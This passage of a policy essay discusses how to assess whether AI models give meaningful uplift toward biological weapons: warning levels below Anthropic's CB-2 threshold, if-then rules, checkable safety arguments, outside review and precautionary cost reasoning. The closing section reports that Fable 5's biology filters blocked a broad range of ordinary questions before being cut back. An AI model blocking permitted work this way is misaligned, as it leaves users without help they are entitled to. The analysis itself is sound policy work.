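With intimate imagery, people could learn from the first thousand victims and still protect most of the later ones, but a pandemic might do most of its damage in a single event. Waiting for the first case as evidence would then mean accepting the catastrophe. Smaller incidents, such as a failed attempt or an arrest, may come first, and investigators could learn a lot from them, but nobody can count on such a warning.

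### Warning levels below the threshold

CB-2 is easier to rule out than to confirm, because a single serious weakness is enough to show that a model hasn't crossed it, while confirming that it has takes evidence about every stage from design to release. Suppose a weapon requires six rare kinds of expertise, and a team has a 1 in 3 chance of recruiting each specialist. Its chance of recruiting all six is 1 in 729. A model that replaces five of them raises this to 1 in 3 but stays below CB-2, because the team still has to recruit the sixth.

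One remedy is to keep CB-2 as a limit and add warning levels below it, based on what testers can measure. A developer could promise extra safeguards if generalists using the model matched specialists on a harmless design problem, or if an expert could make a plan sound with fewer than a set number of corrections. It would publish the levels before testing. Results that reached a warning level but fell short of CB-2 would then lead to extra safeguards, and the developer would have to explain any decision not to add them.

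Anthropic already acts below the threshold, but at its own discretion. It gave Fable 5 new filters that pass requests about advanced biological research to a weaker model, even though it had concluded that the underlying model was below CB-2. It kept them for the 5.1 models. With a published warning level, that response would have been predictable, and other developers would have known what result prompted it.

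The rice exercise shows how hard it would be to set such a level well. A rule requiring safeguards whenever generalists beat specialists would have applied to Mythos 5 in June but not to Mythos 5.1 in September, even though Anthropic considered Mythos 5.1 slightly more capable. With five or six teams, chance could determine whether safeguards were required. Developers would need larger exercises, or a rule that safeguards stay in place until strong evidence shows they are unnecessary.

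### If-then rules

Warning levels work best when people have agreed on the response beforehand. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (RAND, December 2026), Berke, Haydon and colleagues propose doing this for AI tools built specifically for biology. They argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools. Their framework links particular hazardous abilities to particular policy responses, and includes steps governments can take to prepare before a tool reaches a threshold.

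An advantage of an if-then rule is that people agree on it before they know whose product it will affect. It also lets them postpone an expensive measure without abandoning it, which should appeal to those who think the danger is still speculative. For example, a government might agree to require checks on users once a tool passes a stated test, and build the system for those checks in the meantime.

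But the "if" has to be something people can observe. CB-2 already works somewhat like an if-then rule, but nobody can test its condition. Anthropic was also able to rewrite that condition between one model and the next. A government rule would be harder to change, though officials would need the expertise to update it when a test became too easy, and the authority to enforce it. Gounder points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily, with no legal guardrails in place, when it blocked the suspicious biological research it reported in September.

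### Written arguments that outsiders can check

Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail, ahead of time, which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For CB-2, they would have to show that threat actors will not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe, either by using the model as a product or by stealing its weights.

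A structured safety argument breaks a conclusion like this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does this for the risk that its models might act against people's wishes, using eight main claims and several supporting ones. For CB-2, a similar argument might claim that the model rarely produces new ideas, that better prompting would not change this, and that results from 16 hours also hold for a project lasting months. The red-teaming supports the first claim well. Stating the last claim separately makes it obvious that it has almost no support.

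The format doesn't guarantee a good argument, because a company can choose its claims to suit its evidence. According to the policy, developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. METR (2026) did this kind of review for an earlier Risk Report's section on AI that automates AI research. It published its original review and an updated one covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

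The biological verdicts have had less scrutiny. Outside firms ran or graded some of the tests of Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic's account of the chemical and biological assessment mentions no outside body that checked the overall conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but did not. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should at least request one next time. Independent reviewers could read the experts' full comments, which Anthropic can't publish without helping attackers, and judge whether the comments support the conclusion.

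SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* objects that companies often decide what outside evaluators may test and have no duty to act on the findings. It recommends that the US government require independent biological tests for any model it buys or uses. It also suggests protecting developers from some legal liability if they submit their models for testing and address the risks the testers find. An independent reviewer could catch a weak inference or a badly designed exercise before the release, though they still couldn't observe the catastrophe itself.

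### Precaution and imagined harms

Another approach is to demand less proof when the possible harm is greater. Suppose a set of safeguards would halve the risk of a pandemic that kills 30 million people, and would cost society $1 billion a year, mainly in delayed research. If each life is worth $1 million, the safeguards pay for themselves once the yearly chance of the pandemic without them exceeds 1 in 15,000. No uplift study could establish a chance that small, so an assessor who insisted on statistical proof would reject safeguards that were well worth having.

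The obvious objection is that this reasoning can justify almost any restriction. If someone claims that the harm would be human extinction, or eight billion deaths, the same safeguards are justified at a chance of about 1 in 4 million. Nobody can tell 1 in 4 million from 1 in 400 million, so whoever imagines the worst outcome wins the argument. Fears about GPT-2 show that researchers can sincerely worry about a danger that doesn't appear.

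Applying the calculation to restricting a model as well as releasing it removes part of this problem. Strict filters might slow the development of a vaccine. If the filters raised the yearly chance of an equally deadly natural pandemic by 1 in 30,000, they would cancel the whole benefit in the first example. That figure is as hard to measure as the chance of an attack, so someone who counts remote dangers from releasing a model should also count remote dangers from restricting it.

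Pandemics have killed millions, and governments have run secret biological weapons programmes. The unproven part is that a model would enable a team to succeed where it would otherwise have failed. A claim that rests partly on past events deserves more weight than one in which every step is imagined, if the person making it specifies who the attackers are, which step currently stops them and how the model would help them past it. Kapoor and colleagues' framework requires much of this, but it offers no way to assess dangers that nobody has thought of.

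The claim should also be falsifiable. Someone who thinks Mythos-class models can replace specialists could say in advance that they would lower their estimate if specialist teams clearly beat generalist teams in a 40-team exercise where every team uses the model. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could also name a result that would change their mind. If neither can think of one, more testing won't settle the matter, and they probably disagree about values or about how many attackers exist.

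A precaution should need a stronger case if it burdens users more or is harder to reverse. Fable 5's biology filters were easy to reverse but annoyed many users. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that the filters sent a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biological questions to a weaker model. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic cut these blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. This suggests that most of the original blocks were unnecessary, and Anthropic corrected the mistake within two months of the launch.
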